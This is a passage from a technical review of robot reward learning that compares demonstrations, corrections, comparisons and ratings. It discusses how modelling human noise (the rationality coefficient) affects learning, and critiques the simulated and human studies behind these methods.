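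Bıyık and colleagues checked the theorem with simulated users on four tasks, again with 100 random true rewards each. They compared three conditions: one demonstration followed by 15 questions, 15 questions followed by the demonstration, and 15 questions alone. The robot chose its questions from a bank of 500,000 random ones, and the demonstration was the movement with the highest true reward in that bank. Human control error could not affect this demonstration, so the researchers raised β_D from 0.02 to 0.2, which gave it ten times as much weight as demonstrations had in the other experiments.

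Questions alone did much worse than either of the other conditions, especially early on. Giving the demonstration first was consistently better than giving it after the questions, but the differences were small, and smallest on Fetch. The researchers used a single demonstration because using more would have made the difference between the orders very small.

Whether there was a demonstration thus mattered far more than when it came, at least when the demonstration was close to ideal. Bıyık and colleagues did not test either point with people. They also limit their advice on order to demonstrations and one kind of question. With several kinds of question, they expect the best order to depend on how informative each kind is and how much effort it takes. The most informative kind can also change with β.

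### Later studies with people

No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made the missing comparison between people who only answer questions and people who first give their own demonstration. Several recent studies with people vary only how the robot chooses its questions, as Tung and colleagues did. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), participants ranked sets of three robot behaviours selected using information gain or one of two other methods. Demonstrations supplied the library of movements, but learning started from a uniform belief.

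Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, came closer. Their method starts from a rough reward, called a prior, and trains a neural network on comparisons to correct it. Five volunteers answered 400 questions about a simulated robot that had to open a window. With the prior, the robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with comparisons alone. But the prior was a hand-written formula for the distance between gripper and object, not learned from demonstrations. Volunteers also saw the total reward of each clip as a "soft reference", so their answers were not fully independent of the reward function.

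Cao and colleagues tested a prior learned from 50 demonstrations, but only with scripted teachers. When 10% of the teacher's answers were wrong, a robot learning to press a button succeeded in 46.5% of attempts with this prior, 16.0% with comparisons alone, and 98.8% with a prior that an engineer wrote as a simple formula. But the demonstration-based prior did best on tasks where the robot worked from camera images.

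Cao and colleagues also found that how a system combines demonstrations and comparisons can greatly affect its success rate. On the button task, they trained a neural reward model on demonstrations and then continued training it on comparisons. Success stalled at 20%. When they left the demonstration-based reward unchanged and learned a separate correction from the comparisons, success reached 100%. They attribute the first method's poor result to the abrupt change of training objective. DemPref avoids this problem because it updates probabilities over a short list of weights and has no network to retrain.

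The study by Merker and colleagues comes closest to the missing comparison, because its participants answered questions under two conditions with different starting beliefs about the reward. Both beliefs came from the same simulated demonstrations, which ignored either the laptop or the person at the table. One condition used the resulting belief unchanged. The other kept what had been learned about the remaining features, erased what had been inferred about the neglected one, and pushed the weights of irrelevant objects towards zero. After 10 questions, the corrected belief led to significantly higher reward (p = 0.003 without explanations).

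This agrees with their simulations, in which the corrected belief was 11.3% better on average after 10 questions. Correcting only the irrelevant objects helped less, so much of the gain seems to come from erasing the misleading part of the demonstrations. The result shows that a flawed demonstration can hold back learning from people's answers. But every condition started from one of these two beliefs, so we can't tell whether the participants would have done better with no demonstration at all.

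Merker and colleagues also ran learned rewards on a real arm that carried a knife through a kitchen, past a stove and a cat. They learned the rewards offline, against a known true reward. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to the cat, 10 questions starting from the uncorrected belief did not correct for this, and the arm carried the knife noticeably closer to the cat than with the corrected belief.

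## Demonstrations, corrections and preferences given to a robot arm

DemPref can only learn trade-offs between features that an engineer has programmed in advance. If those features don't include the mug's tilt, no amount of feedback will teach the robot to keep the mug upright. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2024; preprint 2022) proposed a method that doesn't need preprogrammed features. It learns from corrections as well as demonstrations and comparisons (the "preferences" in the title).

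### Ranking each input above its neighbours

The reward model is a neural network that scores each state of the arm, and a movement's reward is the sum of these scores. The network learns only from ranked pairs of movements. A comparison supplies such a pair directly. For a demonstration, the program invents the losing movements by bending the demonstrated path at random:

alternative = demonstration + M · λ

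where λ is a list of random numbers, one for each time step, and M is a matrix that spreads them smoothly along the path. The result is a plausible movement close to the one the person showed, and the network learns to score it lower.

A corrected segment should score above the segment the robot was executing, because the person made the effort to change it. It should also score above randomly bent versions of itself, assuming the person moved the arm to about the right place. For every pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the noisy-choice formula gives to the better movement, with β fixed at 1 for all feedback types.

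The total loss is the sum of the losses for demonstrations, corrections and comparisons. Each pair adds to it, so a designer can give one type of feedback more weight by generating more pairs for it. Mehta and Losey gave the three types equal weight. The designer chooses these weights, and they do not change for someone who steers badly but compares well. The program can generate any number of alternatives to a demonstration, but a person gives only a few answers to comparisons, so the program samples those answers repeatedly to produce the required number of pairs.

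The robot trains three such networks on the same data. If the networks disagree about two movements, the robot can ask the person to choose between them, using the information-gain rule from the later version of DemPref. An optimiser then searches for the highest-scoring path, so the robot does not have to do reinforcement learning by trial and error next to a person. By default, demonstrations come first, then corrections, then comparisons. Mehta and Losey base this order on the DemPref theorem.

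The method assumes that a person's input is, on average, better than the alternatives. Mehta and Losey point out that this fails if someone can't reach the far side of the table, because all their demonstrations then stop short of the goal. The same person could still recognise a movement that goes all the way, so they suggest that a robot could use comparisons to find out which feedback types are biased, though they did not test this.

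### Seven combinations in simulation

Mehta and Losey tested what each feedback type contributes by having 15 simulated humans teach a simulated seven-jointed arm to carry coffee. In one task the cup had to stay close to the table, and in the other it had to avoid passing over a laptop. Every learner got six interactions.

| Learner | Six interactions | Simulated humans | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
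| Mehta and Losey, one type (three versions) | 6 of that type | yes | no |
| Mehta and Losey, two types (three versions) | 3 of each | yes | no |
| Mehta and Losey, all three types | 2 of each | yes | yes |
| Behaviour cloning | 6 demonstrations | yes | yes |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 6 demonstrations | yes | yes |
| Atari method | 2 demonstrations, 4 comparisons | yes | yes |
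| Feature-based learner | 2 of each | yes | no |

Behaviour cloning copies the person's actions without learning a reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning learns a reward that distinguishes the person's movements from the robot's own attempts, and trains the robot on it. The Atari method, from 2018, starts from demonstrations and learns a reward from comparisons. The feature-based learner uses the framework of Jeon and colleagues and is given all the relevant features from the start.

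The version with all three types of feedback had significantly lower regret (p < 0.05) than each of the other six versions, behaviour cloning, the adversarial method and the Atari method. Its regret did not differ significantly from that of the feature-based learner (p = 0.548), although it learned the reward from scratch.

The robot received six pieces of feedback in total, so adding one type meant giving up some of another. Replacing three of six corrections with comparisons raised the regret, but replacing one demonstration and one correction with comparisons lowered it when the robot started with three of each. The value of a comparison therefore depended on what other feedback the robot had received, and an experiment with only two types could have led to the opposite conclusion about comparisons.

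Among the six incomplete versions, corrections alone and corrections with demonstrations did best. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing. The simulated human gave all its demonstrations before the robot learned anything, whereas each correction responded to the robot's latest attempt. Some of the advantage of corrections may therefore come from seeing the robot's mistakes first. Having the simulated human give demonstrations one at a time, between the robot's attempts, would have separated the effect of timing from the effect of the type of feedback.

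### When the robot lacks a feature

Two further experiments used simulated humans and physical robot arms to test what happens when the engineer's list of features is incomplete. In the first, 10 simulated humans gave one demonstration and 19 corrections. The comparison methods were Coactive, which assumes the list of features is complete, and FERL, which learns missing features from extra demonstrations made for that purpose.

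With all features available, Mehta and Losey's method matched FERL and Coactive at keeping the arm near the table, but did worse than FERL at avoiding a laptop and worse than both at keeping a cup upright. With one feature missing, it did better than both on the laptop and cup tasks. On the table task, it did better than FERL but not significantly better than Coactive (p = 0.074). With no features, it did better than both on all three tasks. FERL had received 10 demonstrations per missing feature on top of the 20 interactions, so its worse results were not due to receiving less feedback.

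The second experiment compared the method with DemPref, using 500 simulated humans with random reward weights. Each gave one demonstration and answered 10 comparison questions. DemPref did better when it had all three relevant features. When it lacked one, its performance got worse with more answers, because it fitted every answer using only the other two. The answers contained only random noise around the true reward, so an incomplete list of features can produce an error that looks like a systematic gap in the person's feedback.

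Mehta and Losey also found that a demonstration followed by comparisons beat a demonstration alone. The demonstration-only condition had 10 fewer interactions, so the result could reflect the amount of feedback. The test with seven combinations avoids this problem.

### Fifteen participants and three assigned tasks

For the user study, Mehta and Losey recruited 15 people on campus, split them into three groups of five and assigned each group one task. The groups taught the arm to carry a cup close to the table (Table), to reach the goal while keeping away from the person (Proximity), or to scoop with a cup and pour at the goal (Cup). Each participant taught their task to four learners in varying order: the full method, behaviour cloning, the adversarial method and the Atari method.

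On Proximity, the full method had lower regret than all three rivals. On Table and Cup, Mehta and Losey report significantly lower regret only against the adversarial method and the Atari method. With simulated humans, the full method had a clear advantage over behaviour cloning in results pooled over two tasks. The study with people did not confirm that advantage on Table, the only task both experiments share, but with five participants per task it could easily have missed a real difference.

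After watching what the robot had learned, participants rated it as learning best with the full method (p < 0.05 against each of the other methods). They preferred to use the full method again over the adversarial method and the Atari method, but did not significantly prefer it to behaviour cloning (p = 0.353). Waiting time may have influenced these preferences, since teaching and training took about 10 minutes with the full method and with behaviour cloning, and more than 15 with the other two.

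The survey also asked whether participants liked giving different types of feedback or would rather repeat a single type. Their answers hardly differed between the four learners (p between 0.427 and 0.689), and their ratings of how easy it was to give feedback hardly differed either. Participants thought the robot had learned better, but there is no sign that they enjoyed giving different types of feedback.

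### Beating a rival and removing a feedback type

The study with participants changed the learner along with the feedback types, so it was not an ablation. Unlike behaviour cloning, the full method uses corrections and comparisons, learns a reward, and searches for the best path under that reward. It also differs from the Atari method, because it uses corrections and does not need reinforcement learning, which usually requires far more data than six interactions provide. Any of these differences could explain why the full method did better.

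In the simulation, behaviour cloning had lower regret than Mehta and Losey's method when both learned from six demonstrations. When both learned from demonstrations and comparisons, the Atari method had higher regret than theirs, which they attribute to the small amount of data. Changing the algorithm could therefore lower or raise regret even when the types of feedback stayed the same. The user study does not separate the effect of the algorithm from the benefit of a third type of feedback.

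The equal budget rules out the explanation that the full method did better simply because people interacted with it more often, but it does not equalise effort or information. Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations are the most informative type of feedback when the budget is small. If that also holds for real people, the six demonstrations given to behaviour cloning contained more information than the mixture given to the full method, so the budget did not favour the full method.

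Mehta and Losey gave participants all three types because this had worked best in simulation. That is a sensible way to choose a method for a user study, but it leaves the evidence for combining types coming only from simulated humans. Practical limits don't seem to have prevented them from testing the combinations with real participants. Going by the times above, the four learners took each participant more than 50 minutes, while the full method and its three two-type versions would have taken about 40.

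### Ablations with people

Nobody seems to have run that experiment since. The human studies from 2025 and 2026 either test fewer types or add several at once.

The cleanest ablation combines two types, physical corrections and speech. In 2026, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, in *QuickLAP*, had people correct a simulated car with a steering wheel while telling it what they wanted. A language model reads the words and suggests how the weight of each feature should change. The learner then updates each weight:

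new weight = old weight + (σ² · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ · σ² + 1)

ΔΦ is how much the correction changed the feature, μ is the weight change the language model suggests, and σ² is the uncertainty of that suggestion. Λ sets how strongly the learner favors the old weight, and it is small for features that the words seem to refer to. If the suggestion is certain (σ² near 0), the weight changes by μ. If it is very uncertain, the weight changes by ΔΦ/Λ.

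With simulated humans, adding physical corrections to language did not reduce the error in the learned weights. On a robot arm, the error was 0.043 with language alone, 0.044 with both and 0.102 with corrections alone. In the hardest driving scene, it was 0.202 with language alone and 0.206 with both. A pilot with 12 expert users showed a similar pattern.

The result was different with fifteen non-expert drivers. The error was 0.46 with both types of feedback, significantly lower than with language alone (0.57) or corrections alone (0.58), and participants ranked the combination first. Abi Nader and colleagues explain that the simulated humans' phrases corresponded directly to the robot's features, whereas people said things like "move to the right lane", which matches none of them. One participant told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. Relying on the simulation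 would have led to dropping the physical corrections, which would have increased the error with these drivers. The comparison may understate the value of corrections, because even in the language-only version the language model received information about how each correction had changed the features. The reward was again assigned, since participants first watched the driving they were supposed to teach.

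*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) found less benefit from combining signals in an ablation on 876 corrections that 120 real participants had given to a robot arm. The researchers separated when the person stepped in, which suggests that the robot's behaviour had been getting worse, from how the person changed the movement. Combining the two signals was not significantly better than using the best single signal, either for inferring the person's goal or for predicting when they would step in, though it came close to the best on both tasks. Both signals come from one type of feedback, and the researchers tested them on recorded data without letting a robot act on the result.

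In other recent work, no group of participants gave all the feedback. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 participants typed corrections to match preferences the researchers had set, and the learner combined these with expert demonstrations. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let a person correct the robot by moving objects in the scene instead of moving the arm. When a harmless cup stood next to a laptop, pushing the arm away could not show which of the two it should avoid, but moving the laptop could, at least for one of their models. They generated all the feedback themselves and plan a user study.

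*The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning* (Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer, 2025) is the human study with the most types of feedback. Thirty-three people with no experience of the robot taught an arm to play minigolf. Fifteen could only say which of two movements they liked, with "both" and "neither" as options. The other 18 could also demonstrate, mark a movement as a model or as one to avoid, return to a saved movement, and adjust the robot's speed and how widely it explored. Across 80 movements, the robot holed the ball a median of 5 times in the first group and 26.5 times in the second (p = 0.0013). The second group had all the extra options at once, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of them. Some, such as the speed slider, control the robot directly and give little information about what the person wants.

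Beierling and colleagues could teach the task in fewer than 20 movements with a strategy that included demonstrations, but their participants demonstrated so rarely that the researchers left demonstrations out of the analysis of preferences. In Mehta and Losey's study, by contrast, participants kept demonstrating the whole task when the robot learned by behaviour cloning or the adversarial method. They were free to correct just part of a movement, but the robot was still too far off after two demonstrations. A simulated human is programmed to give two of each type of feedback, but people who can choose may hardly use a type that the learner depends on.

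## Fitting a separate noise level to each feedback type

Mehta and Losey set the rationality coefficient β to 1 for every feedback type. Most of the DemPref experiments used 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons. These values determine how much weight a learner gives each piece of feedback, but designers usually choose them by hand. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether it is worth measuring β in people separately for each type. They simulated demonstrations, comparisons and stops, then collected demonstrations and comparisons from seven participants.

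### Estimating β from a known reward

When someone's answer contradicts the learned reward, either the person slipped or the learned reward is wrong. Ghosal and colleagues remove this ambiguity with a calibration phase. They tell the person which reward to pursue, collect feedback, and look for the β that makes this feedback most likely under the noisy-choice formula. For a single choice, that means maximising

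β · r(chosen option) − log Σ exp(β · r(option))

where r is the known reward and the sum runs over everything the person could have chosen. For several choices, the terms add up.

Suppose a person answers ten comparisons in which one option is better by 2 units, and gets eight right. The maximum-likelihood estimate of β is ln(8/2) / 2, or about 0.69. If they get all ten right, the likelihood keeps rising with β, so there is no finite estimate. A short calibration can therefore show that someone is unreliable, but it can't measure precisely how reliable a careful person is.

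The simulated tasks took place on a 10-by-10 grid with tiles in four colours. The true reward assigned a number to each colour, and the learner kept a belief over 1,000 candidate rewards. Calibration used 20 pieces of feedback, five for each of four known rewards. The learner then got five pieces of feedback on a new reward. The estimates of β were off by about 0.05 on average.

Ghosal and colleagues scored the learned rewards by performance regret, scaled so that 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than moving at random. With very noisy simulated humans, the fitted β gave significantly lower regret than a default β of 1 and about the same regret as the exact β.

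### Why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it

If a person picks an option that is worse than the best one by Δ under the true reward, then

P(choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−β̂ · Δ)

where β̂ is the value the learner assumes. When the mistake costs 2 units of reward, the bound is 0.14 at β̂ = 1 and 0.82 at β̂ = 0.1. At β̂ = 10 it is about two in a billion, so a single slip almost rules out the true reward.

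How much this matters depends on the competing candidates. If a rival reward ranks the two options in a comparison the other way round by the same 2 units, the mistaken answer favours the rival by 7.4 to 1 at β̂ = 1, but only by 1.2 to 1 at β̂ = 0.1. A learner with a low β̂ changes its estimates less after each answer, so it is misled less by mistakes but also learns less from correct answers.

In the simulations, underestimating β did little harm. Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that if the person never errs, the true reward remains a best-fitting explanation whatever β̂ the learner assumes. But the proof compares only the numerators of the noisy-choice formula. Suppose the person picks the better of two routes, which is better by 1 unit under the true reward but by 2 under another candidate. At β̂ = 1, this choice has a probability of 0.88 under the other candidate and only 0.73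 under the true reward, so the true reward is not the best fit, and only the simulations support guessing low.

The effect of underestimating β also depends on the measure used. Underestimation increased the squared error between the learned and true reward values, but regret stayed about the same because quite different reward values can lead to the same route. Ghosal and colleagues' advice to err on the low side is reasonable for a robot that only has to pick a good route.

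### Three biases in planning

People's errors can also have a direction. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, had shown how to inject such biases into a simulated human by distorting its planning. A planner works out the value V of each position from the positions it can reach next:

V(here) = highest average, over the possible actions, of [r + γ · V(next)]

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Ghosal and colleagues used three of these distortions.

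Myopia lowers the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps ahead counts for 0.1% of its size, so a distant goal has almost no influence. The short-sighted simulated human in B-Pref neglects the early steps of a clip, whereas the myopic one here neglects the late steps.

Attention to extremes replaces the sum of rewards with the larger of the immediate reward r and (1 − α) · r + α · V(next). The simulated human judges a route by its best moment when α is close to 1, however long the bad stretches are, and considers only the immediate reward when α is close to 0.

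The simulation models optimism by multiplying the probability of each outcome by exp(τ · value) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If two outcomes are equally likely and the value of one is higher by 1, an optimist with τ = 2 gives the better one a probability of 88%. A negative τ produces a pessimist.

In each case, the simulated human then made noisy choices with β = 1 based on its distorted values. For demonstrations, fitting β lowered regret under myopia and attention to extremes. It did not help with optimism, and regret rose as τ moved away from zero. When Ghosal and colleagues combined myopia with attention to extremes, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the last two figures are too close to tell apart. Fitting β also helped with myopic comparisons but made no significant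 difference for myopic stops.

The three biases differ in how closely random noise can approximate them. Under myopia, the fitted β was almost the same whichever reward the simulated human pursued, so a value fitted during calibration could be reused for a new reward. With very strong myopia (γ = 0.1), β could still be reused and the fit was close, but the learner couldn't tell the candidate rewards apart because they all fitted about equally well. Under optimism, β varied more, and at the most extreme settings no candidate reward explained the behaviour well.

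A fitted β determines how heavily the learner weights the feedback, but it does not capture the direction of the errors. If the feedback is systematically wrong, a learner with a low β therefore still learns a wrong reward, only more slowly. Five pieces of feedback per reward are too few to test this.

Chan and colleagues studied the same problem with a fixed β. When the simulated human was biased, a learner that assumed noisy choices with β = 10 could do worse than one that ignored the feedback and kept its initial belief. Setting β so high may explain part of this result. For myopic demonstrations, Ghosal and colleagues found that raising the assumed β to 5 increased regret relative to the fitted method, and lowering it to 0.5 narrowed the gap.

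A learner that knows the bias can even benefit from it. In Chan and colleagues' driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever speed they preferred, so a learner could infer almost nothing about the reward from their behaviour. A driver who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. The information gained was 0.004 for the far-sighted driver and 0.696 for the short-sighted one, on a scale where 1.39 means the reward is identified with certainty. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength often still did better than one that assumed noisy choices.

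All of this comes from simulation, partly because researchers cannot assign biases to participants, who already have a mixture of them, as Chan and colleagues explain.

### Which question the robot asks

Ghosal and colleagues calculated the expected information gain for simulated humans who had the same reliability, β, with every feedback type. Demonstrations were the most informative at high β, as one might expect, because a demonstration is a choice among all possible movements and a comparison is a choice between two. At low β, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations.

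A noisy person has many more ways to go wrong in a demonstration than in a choice between two routes. Suppose there are 100 possible routes and one is better than all the others by 2 units. At β = 1, the person demonstrates the best route with probability 0.07. If the robot shows them that route and one other, they pick the best one with probability 0.88. At β = 5, both probabilities are above 0.99, and the demonstration has the advantage because it rules out 99 alternatives at once.

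The robot can also use a comparison to leave out options that reveal little. Ghosal and colleagues give an artificial example with a few extreme options and many cautious ones. A noisy demonstrator often settles on a cautious option, which fits many rewards. The robot can instead show two extreme options and force a revealing choice, but it has to guess what to ask about. If the person cares about only one of ten things, nine out of ten questions are about something that doesn't matter to them. In this example, comparisons are always better than demonstrations when there is only one thing to ask about, but when there are more, which is better can depend on β.

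Larian and colleagues found demonstrations most informative at small budgets, but they simulated an ideal teacher, so their result applies to high values of β. The DemPref theorem concerns only the order of feedback and leaves open whether an unreliable demonstrator should give any demonstrations.

When a robot chooses its own questions, β therefore affects both which question it asks and how it interprets the answer. Ghosal and colleagues separated these effects by giving a simulated learner the correct β for one step, both or neither.

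| True β: demonstrations, comparisons, stops | Default β for all types | Where the correct β mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 10, 1 | 1 | choosing the question |
| 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 10 | interpreting the answer |

In the first case, a robot with the correct values asks for comparisons. If it then interprets the answers with β = 1, it underestimates the person's reliability, which does little harm. In the second case, the robot mostly asks for demonstrations even with the default values, and it risks trusting them far too much. A robot that uses one β for everything cannot account for a person who is good at comparing and bad at demonstrating.

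### Seven participants and a slippery grid

The user study used the same kind of colour grid. The screen showed the assigned reward as a list of points per colour, with 250 more for reaching the goal within 25 steps. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards.

Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made the demonstrations hard. Participants steered with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and if they pressed nothing, the marker kept moving in its last direction. A full demonstration lasted about four seconds. When comparing routes, participants had unlimited time, saw both routes drawn on the map, and could read how many steps of each route were on each colour.

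Participants could see the points and step counts on the screen, so they could calculate which route scored higher, much as a simulated human does. This probably explains why their comparisons were close to perfect. People who have to judge a route by their own preferences have no such numbers to use, and their β for comparisons could be much lower.

All participants also gave their 25 demonstrations before their 25 comparisons, so they had more experience with the grid when they compared routes, but they may have been more tired. The study therefore can't show how much of the difference in reliability comes from the type of feedback rather than the interface and the order.

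To test the fitted β, the researchers estimated it from a participant's feedback on four rewards and used it to learn the fifth. Repeating this for every reward and participant gave 35 trials. They then compared regret with the fitted β and with the default of 1, using paired t-tests:

| Feedback used by the learner | Fitted β against default β |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | lower regret, p = 0.02 |
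| Comparisons only | no significant difference, p = 0.34 |
| Active choice between both | lower regret, p = 0.0001 |

This agrees with the simulations. Fitting β helped with feedback types where people were unreliable, made little difference where they were nearly perfect, and helped most when the robot could choose between the two types. The error bars were calculated as if the 35 trials were independent, although each person contributed five. If the t-tests were calculated the same way, the p-values are probably too small.

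All three tests compare a fitted β with a default one for the same kind of learner. Ghosal and colleagues report no test of whether active use of both types beat comparisons alone. Because the comparisons were so good and the demonstrations so bad, the fitted β may have helped mainly by steering the robot away from demonstrations. That would be useful, but it would not show that people teach better with two types than with one.

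The participants also all gave feedback in a fixed order and never answered a question that the robot had chosen for them, so the active learner must have selected from recorded feedback. The study did not measure what it is like to switch between demonstrating and comparing, and the learner did not account for the time and effort that each type of feedback takes.

The study also did not test the claim that comparisons are more informative when a person is equally noisy with both types of feedback, because these participants were far from equally noisy. It did not measure the three biases separately either, and the single number β combines the effects of any biases people had.

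Calibration may be hard outside the laboratory. Ghosal and colleagues describe it as having to "incept" a reward function into someone's head. They cite a driving-simulator study in which similar calibration worked. However, a β measured while someone follows assigned points may not apply when that person is working out what they want.

### Choosing among four interaction types

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, gave the robot more types of feedback to choose from. Before each question, the robot calculates the expected information gain of the best available question of each type (demonstration, correction, comparison and yes-or-no rating) and picks the most informative. It can also divide each gain by the logarithm of that type's cost. The researchers used example costs, not measured in people, of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and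 5 for a rating. Because of the logarithm, a demonstration has to provide only about 1.9 times as much information as a rating to be chosen over it, although it costs four times as much.

The INQUIRE paper tested its method on four simulated tasks with 20 questions each, including landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. On average, INQUIRE learned better than DemPref and better than learners limited to one type of feedback. Its lead was clearest when every question had to start from the same situation. A second demonstration from the same starting point adds little to the first, so switching to another type of feedback helps more. INQUIRE and DemPref also chose questions by different rules, since that version of DemPref used volume removal.

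In the three tasks that allowed demonstrations, INQUIRE asked for one first and then mostly for comparisons, much like DemPref. This choice depends on the β the designer sets. Fitzgerald and colleagues used β = 20 for every feedback type, and their simulated human was as close to optimal as its sampled movements allowed. A person with slippery controls would give a much worse first demonstration, and INQUIRE would still treat it as almost completely reliable.

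Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge this, pointing out that an imperfect demonstration may still complete the task, while a mistaken yes-or-no rating conveys the opposite of what the person meant. For future work, they propose using a separate β for each feedback type and running studies with people.

Soon afterwards, a member of the team ran a study with 11 participants, reported in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023). The participants taught simulated agents that chose among the same four feedback types, with ten interactions per session. They taught the pizza task, with an assigned arrangement of toppings, and the spacecraft task. The study compared two ways of representing the reward. One agent learned only how much each feature matters, and the other also learned what value the person wants for that feature. No participant taught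 an agent limited to a single feedback type, so the study does not test whether letting the agent choose among types helps.

With people, both agents learned the pizza task. In the spacecraft task, the agent that learned only weights improved quickly and then got worse, although both agents had done well with simulated humans. At least part of this apparent gap between people and simulation came from a shortcut in the user study, where the agents had to pick from 2,200 stored movements because computing new ones took minutes per question. When Callaghan reran the simulation with the stored movements, performance fell in a similar way, and the agents chose roughly the same mix of feedback types as they had with people.

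Callaghan's measure of success could also hide errors. Each participant first demonstrated their ideal movement, and the score measured how similar the agent's movement was to that demonstration. In the spacecraft task people steered with a keyboard, so any steering mistakes became part of the standard.

### Reliability without a known reward

More recent work estimates reliability without telling people which outcomes to prefer, mostly for crowdworkers who compare answers from language models. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate a β for each worker together with the rewards of the items they compare. β ranges from −1, for someone who tends to choose the worse item, to 1, for a good worker, and is 0 for someone who clicks at random.

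Their algorithm first holds the rewards fixed and gives each worker a β based on how far the items they chose outscore the ones they rejected. It then holds the β values fixed and recalculates the rewards, so that reliable workers have more influence, random clickers have almost none, and answers from workers with a negative β count in reverse. It repeats both steps until the β values and rewards stop changing.

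Because β has meaning only relative to the units of the reward, Shejole and colleagues fix the average reward at 0 and the typical size at 1. On that scale, they can still tell which workers are more reliable. Their method outperformed earlier ones on real and synthetic data, with a large advantage when there were many spammers.

Without an answer key, however, a worker's reliability is measured by agreement with everyone else. A careful worker with unusual tastes therefore gets a low β, and workers who all share a bias look reliable. FactorBT, an older model that Shejole and colleagues discuss, can capture some directional errors, such as a habit of picking the item in a certain position on the screen, but the designer has to list the possible distractions in advance.

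*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also estimates each annotator's reliability to combine conflicting labels, and gives more consistent labels more weight in training a language model. It assumes that each set of labels reflects one true preference, even on controversial or subjective topics. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) examines how far annotators meet the standard noisy-choice assumption, and treats a label as a random draw from a whole population's preferences. On that view, a 70–30 split can be a real difference of opinion, and a low β would wrongly treat the minority as careless.

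These three studies estimate reliability from comparisons or similar preference labels, and none fits separate values for demonstrations and comparisons from the same person. In principle, a learner could fit these values without calibration. Ghosal and colleagues note that one can fit β to feedback on an unknown reward by averaging over the candidate rewards. But the reliability estimate for each feedback type would then depend partly on how well that type agreed with the others. If someone gives many demonstrations with a tilted mug because the arm is hard to twist, and a few comparisons in which they prefer it level, the learner could conclude that the comparisons are the unreliable feedback.

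## Six feedback types and MAVRL: large tests without participants

To find out which mixtures of feedback work in general, researchers need to test many mixtures on many tasks, with repeated runs. Two studies that share some authors attempted this using only simulated humans. Metz and colleagues learned rewards from six types of feedback in ten environments. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven choices of feedback, built from four types, in six environments.

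### Six types from one reward

In six of the ten environments, a simulated body has to run, walk, hop or swim. These include HalfCheetah, a running robot, and Walker2d, a walking one. In three others, a car drives in traffic, and in the last, a robot arm sweeps an object. Metz and colleagues recorded clips of up to 50 steps from different stages of their experts' training, so they ranged from clumsy to skilled. The program used these clips, the true reward and the trained experts to produce all six types of feedback.

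| Type | What the program reports | What the learner does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | the clip's total reward, sorted into ten bands | fits the score |
| Comparison | which of two clips has the larger total | ranks that clip higher |
| Demonstration | the best expert's run from the clip's starting point | ranks it above random behaviour |
| Correction | the same expert run, paired with the original clip | ranks it above the original |
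| Description | the average reward of a group of similar steps | fits that reward |
| Descriptive comparison | which of two such groups has the higher average | ranks that group higher |

The last two types are additions to the field's usual list. A description conveys how good "situations like this" are. To produce descriptions, the program sorts all recorded steps into 10,000 clusters of similar states and actions and reports each cluster's average reward.

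With error-free feedback, descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally led to the best agents, as one would expect from labels so close to the true reward. A description gives the reward of a typical single step, whereas a rating summarizes up to 50 steps with one of ten scores, and the learner has to work out which steps earned it. To give descriptions, a person would have to assign numbers to thousands of averaged body positions and joint forces, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect.

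The simulated demonstrations and corrections also overlap. Whenever an expert's run beats the original clip, the program saves that run both as a demonstration and as the better clip in a correction. The two records differ only in the losing clip. A person who demonstrates a task and later corrects the robot makes two separate movements, each with its own mistakes.

The best type varied between environments. Demonstrations did best in Swimmer, and other types matched or beat comparisons across the environments. In three environments, some types produced agents as good as the experts, but in Swimmer and Ant the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Metz and colleagues also tried judging clips by how far they fell short of what an expert would have earned, which is closer to how people judge. In the locomotion tasks, this gave nearly the same labels.

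The correlation between the learned reward and the true one did not reliably predict how well the agent performed. In Ant, the correlation was high but the agents were mediocre. In Humanoid, demonstrations led to nearly expert behaviour despite a low correlation. Tung and colleagues scored their participants' feedback by a correlation with the assigned reward, so a high score does not guarantee good behaviour either.

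### One noise level for every type

Metz and colleagues use β for the number that sets the noise in all feedback types. A higher β means more errors, which is the opposite of how the rationality coefficient works.

For ratings, the program adds a random error whose spread is the noise level times 10, the top of the scale, and keeps the result between 1 and 10. For comparisons, it adds a random error to each clip's total reward, with a spread equal to the noise level times the range of all totals, then picks the clip with the higher result. If two clips' totals differ by 20% of that range, the program picks the wrong clip about 8% of the time at a noise level of 0.1 and 39% at 0.5, ignoring the limits at either end. For demonstrations, it shifts every recorded state and action in proportion to how much that quantity normally varies.

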